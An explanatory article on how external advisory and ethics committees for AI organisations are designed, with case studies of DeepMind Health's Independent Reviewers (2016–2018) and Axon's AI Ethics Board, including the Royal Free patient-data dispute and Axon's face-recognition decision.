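# External and international advisory committees for AI organisations

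## What an external advisory committee is and how one is designed

An external advisory committee is a group of people from outside an organisation who give it advice it is free to reject. A standing committee meets repeatedly over an open-ended or multi-year term, while a one-off group dissolves after a single report. AI companies, research programmes and international bodies appoint such committees to comment on what they build, fund or regulate.

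The host is the organisation that sets up the committee and receives its advice. A member is external if the host does not employ them, even if it pays them a fee. The committee's charter sets out its purpose, rights, duties and procedures, and its secretariat is the staff who prepare agendas, papers and reports. In the usual corporate version, according to Wade and Yokoi (2022), writing for the business school IMD, the business picks the members, most of them outsiders, and sometimes adds a few of its own people. Some companies put outsiders and insiders in separate bodies. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for AI governance, gives the example of the software maker SAP, which has an external ethics advisory board and an internal ethics committee.

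A committee's title does not reliably show how much power it has. The U.S. Code (2024) classes boards, commissions, councils, panels and task forces alike as an "advisory committee" when the federal government uses them to obtain advice. A later section of the same chapter, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §1008*, limits them to giving advice unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, and leaves the decision to the President or a federal officer. Companies have no such default, but a company's board, council or panel of outside experts is best treated as advisory until its charter shows otherwise.

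### Advising, deciding, auditing and lobbying

A body with the power to make decisions, rather than only give advice, can bind its host organisation. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) said they knew of only one ethics board in the field with that power, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on its platforms.

An auditor measures an organisation against a fixed standard and reports where it falls short. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did something similar from the outside in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An adviser can also argue that the standard itself is wrong or that the company should not be building the product.

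Experts on the committees of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, are supposed to serve in a personal capacity, not press the interests of whoever sent them as a lobbyist would, and staff have to remind them of this. In *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018), one official says that a committee had shut out observers because funders and other organisations came to influence the debate rather than watch it. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), by contrast, describes US federal committees as a place where experts and affected parties exchange ideas, so some members have a stake in the answer by design.

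### What a committee can contribute

Agenda-setting means influencing which questions, risks or projects the host works on. Schuett and colleagues imagine an ethics board that argues for more safety research, questions a military partnership, or warns that new investors will care more about profit than safety. They expect this to work better where the board can speak directly to the company's directors, and where those directors understand risk and want to address it, though an ethics board usually cannot force them to act.

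Impact assessment is a structured examination of whom a product or policy could help or harm. A committee might compare the company's list of hazards with a published taxonomy and point out gaps, challenge its estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is, or try to get round a safety filter. It might also commission a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its failures. Outsiders can be especially useful at this stage because AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most. But if other teams come to rely on the committee, they may check less carefully themselves, and a committee with time only for a sanity check will not make up for that.

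A committee can also advise on topics for which the host has no settled rule. BSR's *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards*, a consultancy's advice to businesses, gives examples such as automated hiring and AI drug discovery that leaves out key demographic groups. The committee often interprets a principle that the company has already published. Google's AI principles, for instance, included "be socially beneficial", and a committee might have to decide whether releasing an easily misused model would violate it.

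One meeting can do all of this, but each function should produce different evidence. Agenda-setting should lead the host to start, drop or prioritise a project. An assessment should lead to a change in a product, and guidance should lead to a rule or definition that staff use. A press release saying that the company "consulted experts" is not evidence of any of these. Critics call it ethics washing when an ethics body improves an organisation's reputation without changing its decisions.

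### Five design choices

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier wrote for companies that develop the most capable AI systems. They define an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which is broader than an advisory committee because it includes staff committees and boards with binding powers. They ask what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it needs. For each question, they list options and consider which would do more to reduce large-scale harm.

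"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" lists six possible responsibilities: advising the directors, overseeing model releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing the company's risk management as a whole, interpreting its AI principles, and acting as a contact for whistleblowers. A board can hold several of these at once. Reviewing risk management takes a lot of time and a specialised skill that most ethics board members lack, so a part-time board may do it badly. Overseeing model releases is a narrower task, and the paper describes the release decision as one of the most important points at which to intervene. It presents the whistleblowing role as very promising but also as something that could easily make things worse.

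The board can be a separate legal entity under contract with the company or a part of the company. Separation makes members more independent and allows a contract to bind the company, although the worst legal consequence of defying the board is then contractual liability. Members of a separate board also take longer to learn how the company really works, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give up so much control. A board of employees gets information more easily, but senior managers can disband it at will, and its members have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome. A panel of outsiders that a company convenes itself, with no legal existence of its own, can have weaknesses of both structures, because its members may struggle to get information and the company can shut it down.

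The company's directors can pick the board's first members or leave this to a formation committee, which Schuett and colleagues think is often advisable because a bad first appointment can make the whole board fail. They would prefer the board to choose its own later members, since a company that keeps the power of appointment can steer the board over time. They argue that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the member's substantive decisions. Most of the boards they looked at had between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can handle more cases and include more points of view, while a smaller one reaches agreement more easily but is more affected by any one member's conflict of interest (a tie, such as funding or employment, that could bias advice). Directors are more likely to listen to senior people, which matters most for a board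 that can only advise.

People with experience of running these committees disagree about whether to pay members. Schuett and colleagues think that unpaid service suits only part-time or light-touch boards. WHO covers only its experts' expenses, and its staff think this protects independence. BSR, a consultancy, favours a fee because it allows people from underrepresented groups to take part, and says that in its experience fees have not caused conflicts of interest. Neither side offers data. WHO staff conceded that their rules focus on money and give too little attention to other loyalties, such as an expert's ties to a campaigning organisation, and withholding pay does not address those loyalties.

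Poorly designed decision-making rules can prevent a board from acting. If the quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid vote) or the required majority is too high, the board will tend not to act. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency. A board whose decisions are not legally binding can still put pressure on the company by publishing its view, and its members can resign, as nine of the eleven on Axon's board did in 2022. Employees may also threaten to leave, and shareholders may protest. Most of this works only if people outside the boardroom learn of the disagreement, so a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what members may say about what they learn, can remove much of an advisory board's leverage.

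An advisory board's resources are money, information and access to other experts. Budgets range from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars. Direct funding gives the company influence over the board, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route such as a trust. Information is a harder problem than money because an external board depends on public sources and on what the company chooses to share. The company may withhold material, send it late or bury the important part in a long document. Schuett and colleagues suggest cross-checking several sources, since managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' too pessimistic. They expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms.

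This early framework consists of reasoning about options, illustrated with a few real boards. It does not measure whether one design reduced risk more than another. Its main conclusion is that an ethics board mostly supports or duplicates work that others in the company should already be doing, but is worthwhile as an extra layer of defence when the stakes are high. The journal version, *How to design an AI ethics board* (2024), kept the same five headings.

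Later work has supplied some of the missing evidence, though mostly about similar arrangements. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science. Eight of them described an internal board that reviews algorithms. Three of those boards had no decision-making power, while the others approved or blocked tools by vote, by consensus or through their chairs. Four of the eight had no settled measure of success. One finance firm counted the absence of public failures as success, although a firm could go years without a public failure even if its board did nothing. Interviewees thought that support from leadership and a fit with existing regulatory routines mattered most. The sample is small and the boards are internal, but the study suggests that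 many host organisations cannot tell whether their board works.

An extra layer also presumes that there are other layers. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of their twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit, and that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. They scored written commitments, which may understate what companies do. If the gaps are real, an outside committee has more to add, but it lacks both internal audit, its most objective source of information, and a risk officer, the executive best placed to act on its findings.

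### Credible, relevant and legitimate

A well-designed committee can still produce advice that nobody uses. Cash, Clark and colleagues examined this problem in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), using cases from environmental policy and farming, including water management on the US Great Plains and El Niño forecasting in the Pacific, and followed it with a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argue that advice influences decisions when its audience sees it as credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Credible advice is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Relevant advice (their word is "salient") bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time for it. Legitimate advice comes from a process that people regard as fair and respectful of their interests.

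Advice can fail if it falls below the threshold for any one quality, such as relevance or legitimacy. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked relevance because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, worked hard on its credibility in its early years, but participants from developing countries began to question its legitimacy because so few of their scientists took part.

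Raising one quality can lower another. If decision-makers help to frame the questions, the answers become more relevant but may look politically tainted. Scientists who work in isolation protect their credibility but risk answering questions nobody asked. Sometimes the qualities rise together, as when experts from a neglected region bring missing knowledge and a wider sense of ownership. Cash and colleagues offer no formula for the balance, but their cases suggest that a go-between helps. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions for a model of the local aquifer, government scientists built it under peer review, and a local water manager and a farm adviser carried messages between the two groups. In the late 1990s, several Texas districts without such links found that they needed to restrict pumping but had no model to help them persuade anyone. On a committee,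 the secretariat does most of this go-between work.

Cash and colleagues explain when people act on advice, but not whether the advice is right. Their three qualities are perceptions, so a company's engineers and its critics may judge the same panel differently.

WHO's committees show the tension between broad membership and speed at international scale. In 2016, Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed 35 senior staff at its Geneva headquarters about the committees they ran. Nearly all wanted members from more countries, partly because experts from rich countries sometimes had no idea of the conditions in which others would have to apply a guideline. Open calls for nominations help to find a wider range of members, but they take time, and governments want answers quickly. One official explained that under a deadline "the same people come to mind", drawn from existing networks. Another disagreed,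 saying that staff can find suitable people if they are willing to search for a couple of rounds, though this would still delay the committee's start. The study did not measure how long the delay would be, and it included only the staff who convene committees, not the governments waiting for advice.

Keeping members' names secret involves a similar trade-off. WHO withheld the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the 2009 influenza pandemic. Its Director-General, Margaret Chan, later explained that this was to protect them from commercial and other influences. The *British Medical Journal* criticised the lack of disclosure. A review committee found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed the advice, but still recommended that WHO disclose such members' identities and relevant ties when it proposes to appoint them.

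### Five questions for any committee

An outsider can assess a committee's design choices and the three qualities from a few facts that they can often check.

- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
- What do members see? It matters whether the host briefs them before or after it has decided, and whether they can request documents or talk to staff on their own.
- What may they publish? Under WHO's own good practice, nobody alters the text of a committee's report without the members' consent, and the report records dissenting views with reasons. A company panel may have no right to publish anything.
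- Who pays, and what does the payer control? WHO's principles allow funders to watch a meeting but keep them out of weighing the evidence and drafting the advice.
- Must the host answer? A duty to respond obliges it to reply to recommendations, usually in public and by a deadline. Without one, outsiders may be unable to tell advice that the host considered and rejected from advice that nobody read.

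## DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016 and announced at the same time that a panel of outsiders would scrutinise it. The panel members, called the Independent Reviewers, worked for about two and a half years and published two annual reports. They also put most of the specialist studies behind those reports online, and DeepMind replied to both reports in writing, so readers can trace much of the advice from the first finding to the company's response.

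### The dispute over 1.6 million patient records

The unit's first product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff when a patient might have acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that causes few symptoms at first. The app displayed alerts from a standard algorithm that the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's public health service, had already introduced, and it used no AI. Clinicians at the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had approached DeepMind in July 2015.

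To test the app, the Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. Powles and Hodson (2017) reconstructed the deal in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. The data began to flow on 18 November 2015 and included five years of blood tests and hospital admissions, many of them from people who had never had a kidney problem. The eight-page agreement allowed DeepMind to build tools for "a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and did not rule out AI. DeepMind publicly promised never to link the data to Google accounts, products or services, but Powles and Hodson found little or no legal basis for that promise in the company's dealings with the hospital. DeepMind did not mention how much data it held when it announced the project in February 2016, and *New Scientist* revealed the amount at the end of April.

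The two partners argued that DeepMind was helping provide "direct care" to every patient in the dataset, which under NHS rules would have made explicit consent unnecessary. Yet only about one in six in-patients had kidney injury, according to the Royal Free's own figures. In *Royal Free* (2017), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately informed patients. The ICO also rejected the direct-care argument, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, a lawyers' summary of the decision. It found that the trust had not shown why it needed to hand over 1.6 million records. The ICO ruled against the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust controlled the data and DeepMind processed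 it on the trust's instructions. In 2023 the High Court struck out a later claim against Google on behalf of the patients, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision, according to *Private by default*, a 2025 law article.

Accounts differ on whether DeepMind created the panel because of this dispute. Writing for the company in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) said it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". Research Professional News described the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free data. DeepMind announced the panel only about two months before the *New Scientist* story, and the Science Media Centre, which briefs journalists on science, dates the members' invitation to June 2016, after the story. In any case, the company had reason to expect trouble as a Google subsidiary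 asking for medical records.

### Nine reviewers with their own budget

Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who led the health work, chose the members himself. He listed the fields he wanted to cover, then looked for people in them with a reputation for integrity and plain speaking. None of the nine had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*; the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge; and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected chair.

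According to the panel's first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), members signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing on this point". The panel had its own secretariat and chose its own subjects, and its only duty was to produce an annual report. Huppert wrote in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, his account of the panel after it closed, that DeepMind had no say in what that report contained.

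DeepMind also gave the panel £50,000 a year to spend on any outside expert without approval, which was the most distinctive part of the design. A part-time committee can usually judge only what its host chooses to show it, and these reviewers said they did not have the expertise to test DeepMind's software. The budget let them invite three security companies to quote for the job, hire one, send its analysts into the data centre and publish the findings. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar public audit, and it replied that it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

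In its first year the panel spent £59,315 on its secretariat and outside studies, which was more than its budget. DeepMind covered the excess when the panel asked, and promised more if needed. The reviewers therefore controlled how they spent the money but depended on DeepMind's goodwill for anything over the budget.

The members were unpaid to show their independence, but within a year they had concluded that this could not last. Some lost money by doing the work, and those whose employers would not donate their time could do less of it. They considered asking a foundation to pay them, but thought people might wonder why a third party would want to save DeepMind money. They also considered donations to charity in return for their work, but these would have favoured people who could afford to volunteer. They chose a fee from DeepMind, which agreed to pay each member £6,157 a year, the rate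 for a non-executive director in the NHS. The total for nine people would be about £55,000, more than the panel's original budget.

### The 2017 report

The panel hired the law firm Mills & Reeve to advise on the Royal Free data. The firm's lawyer concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence. The reviewers inferred that any breach of data protection law during testing was a matter for the Royal Free, and they would not comment on it. But they criticised the original agreement as unclear, and the lawyer thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would get the data.

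Phil Booth, coordinator of the privacy campaign group medConfidential, said that the reviewers had avoided criticising DeepMind by not looking at what it had done wrong. He also accused DeepMind itself of breaking the law, which goes further than the ICO's ruling against the hospital. But he had found the report's weak point. The public wanted to know whether 1.6 million records should have left the hospital at all, and the panel addressed the narrower question of whether DeepMind was legally responsible. The panel had seen the regulators' correspondence with both partners and could have given an ethical view without prejudging the legal question.

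The security audit was more reassuring. First Base Technologies spent two weeks examining the app, its connections to other systems, the servers, the data centre and the development process. It found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium.

For the clinical review, the panel asked the medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for doctors, to suggest specialists in kidney disease, eye disease and radiotherapy. All the specialists saw promise in DeepMind's projects but thought the company had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new way of working in a hospital. Simon Denegri, an adviser on patient involvement, reviewed DeepMind's work with patients, which the panel praised. But the panel worried that the company was doing much less to talk to the wider public, particularly about Google.

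Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, made the most practical recommendations. It asked for a warning when a phone lost its signal, a better way to handle large numbers of alerts, and a clear statement of who was responsible for responding to each alert. It also found that clinicians could not use the phone's screen while wearing surgical gloves.

DeepMind answered the main recommendations one by one in its July 2017 reply, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers*. The panel checked progress a year later.

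| Recommendation in 2017 | DeepMind's reply | Position in June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all future public-sector contracts | Agreed for all its NHS contracts | New contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil were on its website |
| Deal with every security weakness | Agreed, but said the medium one posed no material risk | Some fixes complete, others planned |
| Consult the royal colleges early | Had met many of them, and now had a separate Health Advisory Board | Further meetings, and new advisory groups that included patients and clinicians |
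| Plan public engagement urgently | Agreed, and scheduled two patient events | A user group of over 50 people and draft values, but still a gap on Google |
| Examine effects on performance management, litigation and staffing | Streams was no different from existing systems that time-stamp staff actions | Streams was not designed for managing performance, and its logs were available for legal cases |
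| Consider infection risks from phones | Hospital guidance already covered them | A matter for hospitals, whose infection teams DeepMind had alerted |
| Give reviewers longer terms and a fee | Agreed to both | Fee agreed, but appointments still for one year, with up to three suggested |

The best evidence that the panel changed a product comes from Hu-Tech's list. By 2018 Streams warned users when they lost their connection. DeepMind had also replaced an ambiguous yes-or-no button, "Will you see this person", with three options, and was looking at ways to let staff subscribe only to the alerts that concerned them. The panel brought Hu-Tech back to check these changes and hired a second specialist, Jane Carthey, to look at how another hospital trust was preparing to use the app.

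The panel followed up less strictly on security. DeepMind's own account listed several fixes as planned, one of them delayed by changes to outside software, yet the panel wrote that the company had "now dealt with these issues" and decided against another audit that year. The weaknesses were minor, so this may have mattered little, but the panel had endorsed regular testing only a year earlier.

DeepMind did not really answer the reviewers' concern about performance management. The reviewers had pointed out that the app's data could show how quickly each clinician responded to an alert, and that a hospital or a court might use this against the clinician. DeepMind replied that it had not built the app for that purpose, but this does not prevent anyone from using the data that way.

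### The 2018 report and monopoly power

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) shifted its focus from DeepMind's past conduct to its possible future. It wrote 12 principles for any healthcare technology company, on matters such as privacy, evidence, competition, profit and the treatment of staff, and DeepMind agreed that the panel could judge it against them each year. Most went beyond what the law required. The company's first self-assessment was detailed where it had good work to report, such as designing software with nurses, but thinner elsewhere. One principle was that the company should obey the spirit as well as the letter of the law, "including taxation", but DeepMind's answer did not mention tax. Another was that contracts should be open-book (with costs and profits visible to the customer) as far as possible, but DeepMind wrote instead about reasonable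 returns and fees tied to results.

The warning about monopoly power reflected the reviewers' concern about lock-in. Technology companies often sell systems that are hard to replace, and the reviewers feared that hospitals might have to stay with DeepMind even when doing so no longer made financial or clinical sense. They were partly reassured by its use of an open standard for exchanging health records, which would let other companies connect their products, and by its plan to build Streams in modules that hospitals could swap. But DeepMind could reverse these technical choices, and the reviewers did not yet know how the company meant to make money. They urged it to publish its business model.

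The reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, ordered DeepMind to break a promise, or if a new chief executive dropped it. They recommended that DeepMind find ways to protect its voluntary commitments in both cases. They also asked it to specify exactly what data could ever pass to the rest of Alphabet. DeepMind's website said that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers saw nothing sinister in this, but thought a reader could reasonably take it for a broken promise.

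DeepMind's reply was shorter than the previous year's. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas "once they're further ahead". He promised to widen the groups that tested its products and to be clearer about the legal agreements with hospitals. The panel had asked about promises that went beyond the law, but King offered no way to protect these voluntary commitments from Alphabet. He stressed instead that DeepMind could use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions.

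The two reports contributed most to impact assessment, where the panel could pay specialists to examine a product and then check whether DeepMind had acted. The 12 principles gave the company guidance on questions it had not settled, though it had used them for only one year. The panel had a much less visible effect on DeepMind's agenda. In 2017 it suggested that DeepMind favour projects linking hospitals with family doctors and mental health care, but neither the next report nor DeepMind's replies mention a project that the company started or dropped as a result.

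The 2018 report also recorded new rules for the panel. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Reviewers would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that it could respond. The panel agreed to both rules, which let DeepMind veto new members but not censor reports. Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, had praised the panel in 2017 and suggested open applications for membership.

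### How much the reviewers could see and do

Huppert says the reviewers could have any information they wanted except confidential patient data, and that no subject was off limits. The reports support his account on several points, recording that the panel saw unredacted contracts and the regulators' letters, and that its security analysts went into the data centre.

Press coverage was less flattering. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* describes the briefing for the first report, where Burbidge told journalists that Streams used a "different kind" of AI. A DeepMind representative later said she might have misspoken, since Streams used no AI. Huppert suggested that DeepMind had meant to apply AI to NHS services but stepped back after finding the data in poor shape. When Quartz asked further, Burbidge said the panel had not discussed with DeepMind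 how its plans for the Royal Free had changed. This was an odd omission, since critics had objected from the start that the contract allowed far more than a kidney app.

These accounts are compatible, because Quartz reported only that the panel had not asked, not that DeepMind had refused it anything. The nine members were busy volunteers who had a right to see everything but still had to know what to look for. Jon Baines, who chaired an association of data protection officers, pointed out that none of them was a data protection specialist. The panel had paid for outside legal advice for its first report, and David Lock, a senior barrister, joined it in 2018.

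According to Huppert, the panel's access had one real limit. Because members had signed no confidentiality agreement, DeepMind could not tell them about matters at Alphabet, or about some dealings with other organisations, that required one. Members were free to publish as a result, but they missed information about Alphabet, which owned DeepMind and whose intentions they most needed to understand.

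The panel's independence is harder to judge. DeepMind chose the first members, paid the panel's costs and later took over the final decision on appointments, and the panel's refusal to comment on the Royal Free transfer suited the company. But the reviewers published awkward findings and repeated them when DeepMind did not act. Huppert calls the result "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how the unit worked but did not convince the public that it deserved trust. He says journalists were used to companies cleaning up such reports before release, so they treated each frank criticism as a hint of something worse. He also asks why the public should have accepted as its representatives nine people it had not chosen.

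### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They wrote that patient data would stay under the hospitals' strict control, but did not mention the reviewers. The *Financial Times* reported that the panel would close, in an article that BIIA reprinted as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. A spokesperson said the panel had been designed for a UK entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort.

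Huppert, who had by then stepped down as chair, told the newspaper he was confident that the hospitals would keep control of their data. Julia Powles, who had studied the original deal, said the move proved that DeepMind's promise about Google was "meaningless without a contractual back-up". The hospitals' contracts still restricted what anyone could do with the records, as Huppert said, but DeepMind's separation from Google had rested on the company's word. The panel had asked in June for something firmer.

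The panel had the same weakness. It could publish without permission, hire its own investigators and embarrass DeepMind, but it was attached to a business unit that the owner could reorganise. Nothing in its published terms required Google to keep it, consult it or explain its closure. Its members also could not finish some of their work. They had been waiting for a peer-reviewed study of whether Streams helped patients, and the *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* appeared only after the announcement. The health team formally joined Google in September 2019, while DeepMind kept the research. When Huppert wrote his retrospective, neither had set up an equivalent panel.

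## Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2018 to 2022

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in April 2018. Its job was to advise on AI products for the police, not to approve them. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that the board would meet twice a year and that Axon hoped AI would eventually free officers from paperwork. The board later published advice on face recognition and licence-plate readers, and Axon followed much of it. In June 2022, nine members resigned together after the company announced a Taser-armed drone over their objections.

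### Who joined and who declined

Most of what outsiders know about how the board worked comes from its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon picked the first members after consulting some of them. Those members suggested others, and the board ratified them. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including former police chiefs, a sheriff, computer scientists, law professors and a community organiser from Chicago. Some of them worried about the board choosing its own successors, and they began to work out a clearer procedure. They also thought the group was not diverse enough, and too American for a company that sold cameras in Britain, Sweden, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

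Axon had also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, partly because members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. More than 40 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, set out wider concerns in an open letter to the board on 26 April 2018. They wanted the board to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical in all circumstances. They argued that people might stay away from protests if the police could identify them there, and that a false match could lead an officer to use force on an innocent person. They also wrote that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities, including survivors of police violence.

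The groups also asked the board to review all of Axon's digital products, not only those that used AI, and to propose contract terms that would let Axon take a product away from a police force that misused it.

The board published the letter with its report and said it regretted the absence of people whose knowledge it needed. By 2022 the board included Jennifer Lynch, a senior lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had signed the letter.

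### Access, secrecy and pay

At their first meeting the members drew up six operating principles, written as promises from Axon. The company would give the board a chance to discuss any new AI application that might carry substantial ethical risks. It would explain how its algorithms worked, what data it trained them on and what inputs they used. It would also describe its security measures and the tools it was building to let others oversee how police used its products. The principles gave the board a right to information but did not require Axon to respond to its advice, so the members had to ask for a public response in their first report.

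Axon's board members accepted limited non-disclosure agreements, unlike DeepMind's reviewers, who had signed none. Members could discuss a product once Axon made it public, but had to keep it secret during development and after that if Axon dropped it. The board may therefore have had successes that outsiders cannot see, since a product that Axon abandoned on its advice would never appear in a report. Members thought the arrangement was worthwhile. Engineers answered their detailed questions in detail, and by June 2019 Axon had not refused them any information. In every case the members knew of, Axon also let them talk to journalists who asked about something the agreements might have covered.

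Employees could take ethical concerns to either of two ombudspeople. Mike Wagers, the Axon employee who managed the company's dealings with the board, was outside the AI team's chain of command. Tracy Ann Kosa, a board member, met staff and could pass on what they said without naming them. The arrangement was close to the whistleblowing role that Schuett and colleagues later described as promising but risky. The board did not say whether anyone had used the arrangement to report a problem.

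Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for attending each of the two full meetings, and covered their travel. Some members declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity.

### Fixing the meetings

Axon took its promise to disclose so seriously that it nearly overwhelmed the board with information. The first meetings lasted about two days each, and staff spent much of that time presenting product ideas. This left members little time to talk to one another, and they had not been able to study the material beforehand. In one case they learned about a product shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it.

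After two meetings, board members complained, and Axon changed how it worked with them. Staff sent written briefings and short videos in advance so that members could arrive with questions. Staff also scheduled meetings around product development, because changes that are cheap during design can become too expensive once engineers have built the product. The board added a subcommittee on face recognition, which held phone calls between meetings.

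Axon also asked the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school that works on police accountability, to be the board's secretariat. Its staff drafted the agendas, checked Axon's presentations in advance, did research and helped write the reports. Axon contributed $20,000 towards the cost. The secretariat gave the part-time members a research staff who did not work for the company. It also gave one organisation a great deal of influence, because the Policing Project's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. Axon told the other members about the arrangement and none objected.

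### The four-step framework

The members wrote a Product Evaluation Framework to guide their own discussions, and they hoped Axon's engineers would use it when the board was not there. It is a way to compare the benefits and drawbacks of one specific use of a technology (a *use case*) rather than of the technology in general.

1. **Describe the use case.** The reviewers say who would use the technology and for what, but leave the details of the design open.
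2. **Assess the benefits.** They identify the problem, estimate its size, and ask how certain it is that the technology would solve it. They consider whether people could find ways round it and whether everyone would share in the gains. "The police need this" is not enough, since someone has to name the public safety goal behind the need. They also look for side benefits, such as fewer arrests for minor offences.
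3. **Assess the costs.** They consider misuse, extra stops and arrests, privacy, racial and other bias, secrecy and violations of legal rights. They also ask about less obvious costs, such as *mission creep* (the gradual spread of a tool to new uses) and how competitors would react to Axon's example.
4. **Consider the design.** They look for features that would increase the benefits and reduce the costs, and may then have to go back and assess both again.

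The board did not think anyone could reduce this to a calculation, because reasonable people would weigh the same costs differently. The order of the steps matters because, if a company has to show a benefit first, critics do not need to prove that a product is harmful before the company drops it. The board wrote that some of its discussions had ended at step 2 because members could not identify a meaningful benefit.

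### A driver without her licence

The board and Axon's staff imagined three uses for face recognition on body cameras, choosing ones they expected to be less controversial. Police might identify a driver who had forgotten her licence, find missing people whose families had registered them, or spot people on a local "most wanted" list. Axon was not necessarily planning any of these. The board commented on the driver example but gave no final verdict on any of the three.

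*Step 1.* An officer stops a driver who does not have her licence with her. The officer's camera captures her face, and software compares it with a database to confirm who she is. Nobody needs to decide yet which database the police would search or how long they would keep the image.

*Step 2.* The benefit is that the officer would not have to take her to the police station merely to establish her identity. The board thought this could be valuable, depending on how often such trips happened. The members with police backgrounds asked around and heard that they might be fairly common, but had no figures. The board also needed to consider how officers already handled such stops. If an officer can usually confirm a driver's identity from her name and date of birth, for instance, the technology would save very few trips.

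That evidence does not show a clear benefit, so the case ends there under the board's general rule that there was "no need to discuss costs" until the benefits were clear.

To restart it, Axon would need data on how many drivers the police take to the station for this reason and how many of those trips a face match would prevent. The reviewers could then move to step 3 and weigh the prevented trips against the harm from false matches and the risk that a police force would start scanning passengers or passers-by. In step 4 they might limit the camera to a single comparison with no stored image, or require a supervisor's approval.

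The board considered one possible safeguard, scanning only drivers who consented. It was sceptical because people often do not feel free to refuse a police officer, and because heavy use of "consensual" searches has contributed to racial disparities in policing.

The other two cases led the board to object to the word "accuracy". A face-matching system can link a face to the wrong person (a false positive) or miss a true match (a false negative), and reducing one error generally increases the other. When police are looking for a missing person with dementia, a few false positives may be acceptable. With a most-wanted list, a false positive could lead an officer to expect a violent encounter with someone who has done nothing.

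### Face recognition and licence plates

The board published its conclusions on 27 June 2019. It found that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and that it worked less well on people of colour, women and young people. Axon agreed the same day to keep the technology off its products, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board* (2019). *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reports that the chief executive, Rick Smith, said current face-matching technology raised serious ethical concerns.

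This became the board's best-known success, but Axon gave up less than it might seem. The company had already told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not have supported continuous scanning for a whole shift. Axon also kept developing software that detects a face, or recognises the same face again within a video, because police can use it to blur people before releasing footage. The board supported this work for the sake of transparency, but noted that Axon could adapt the knowledge to other purposes.

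The refusal was also conditional. The civil rights groups had asked for a permanent ban, but the board said it would reconsider if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well for different groups of people.

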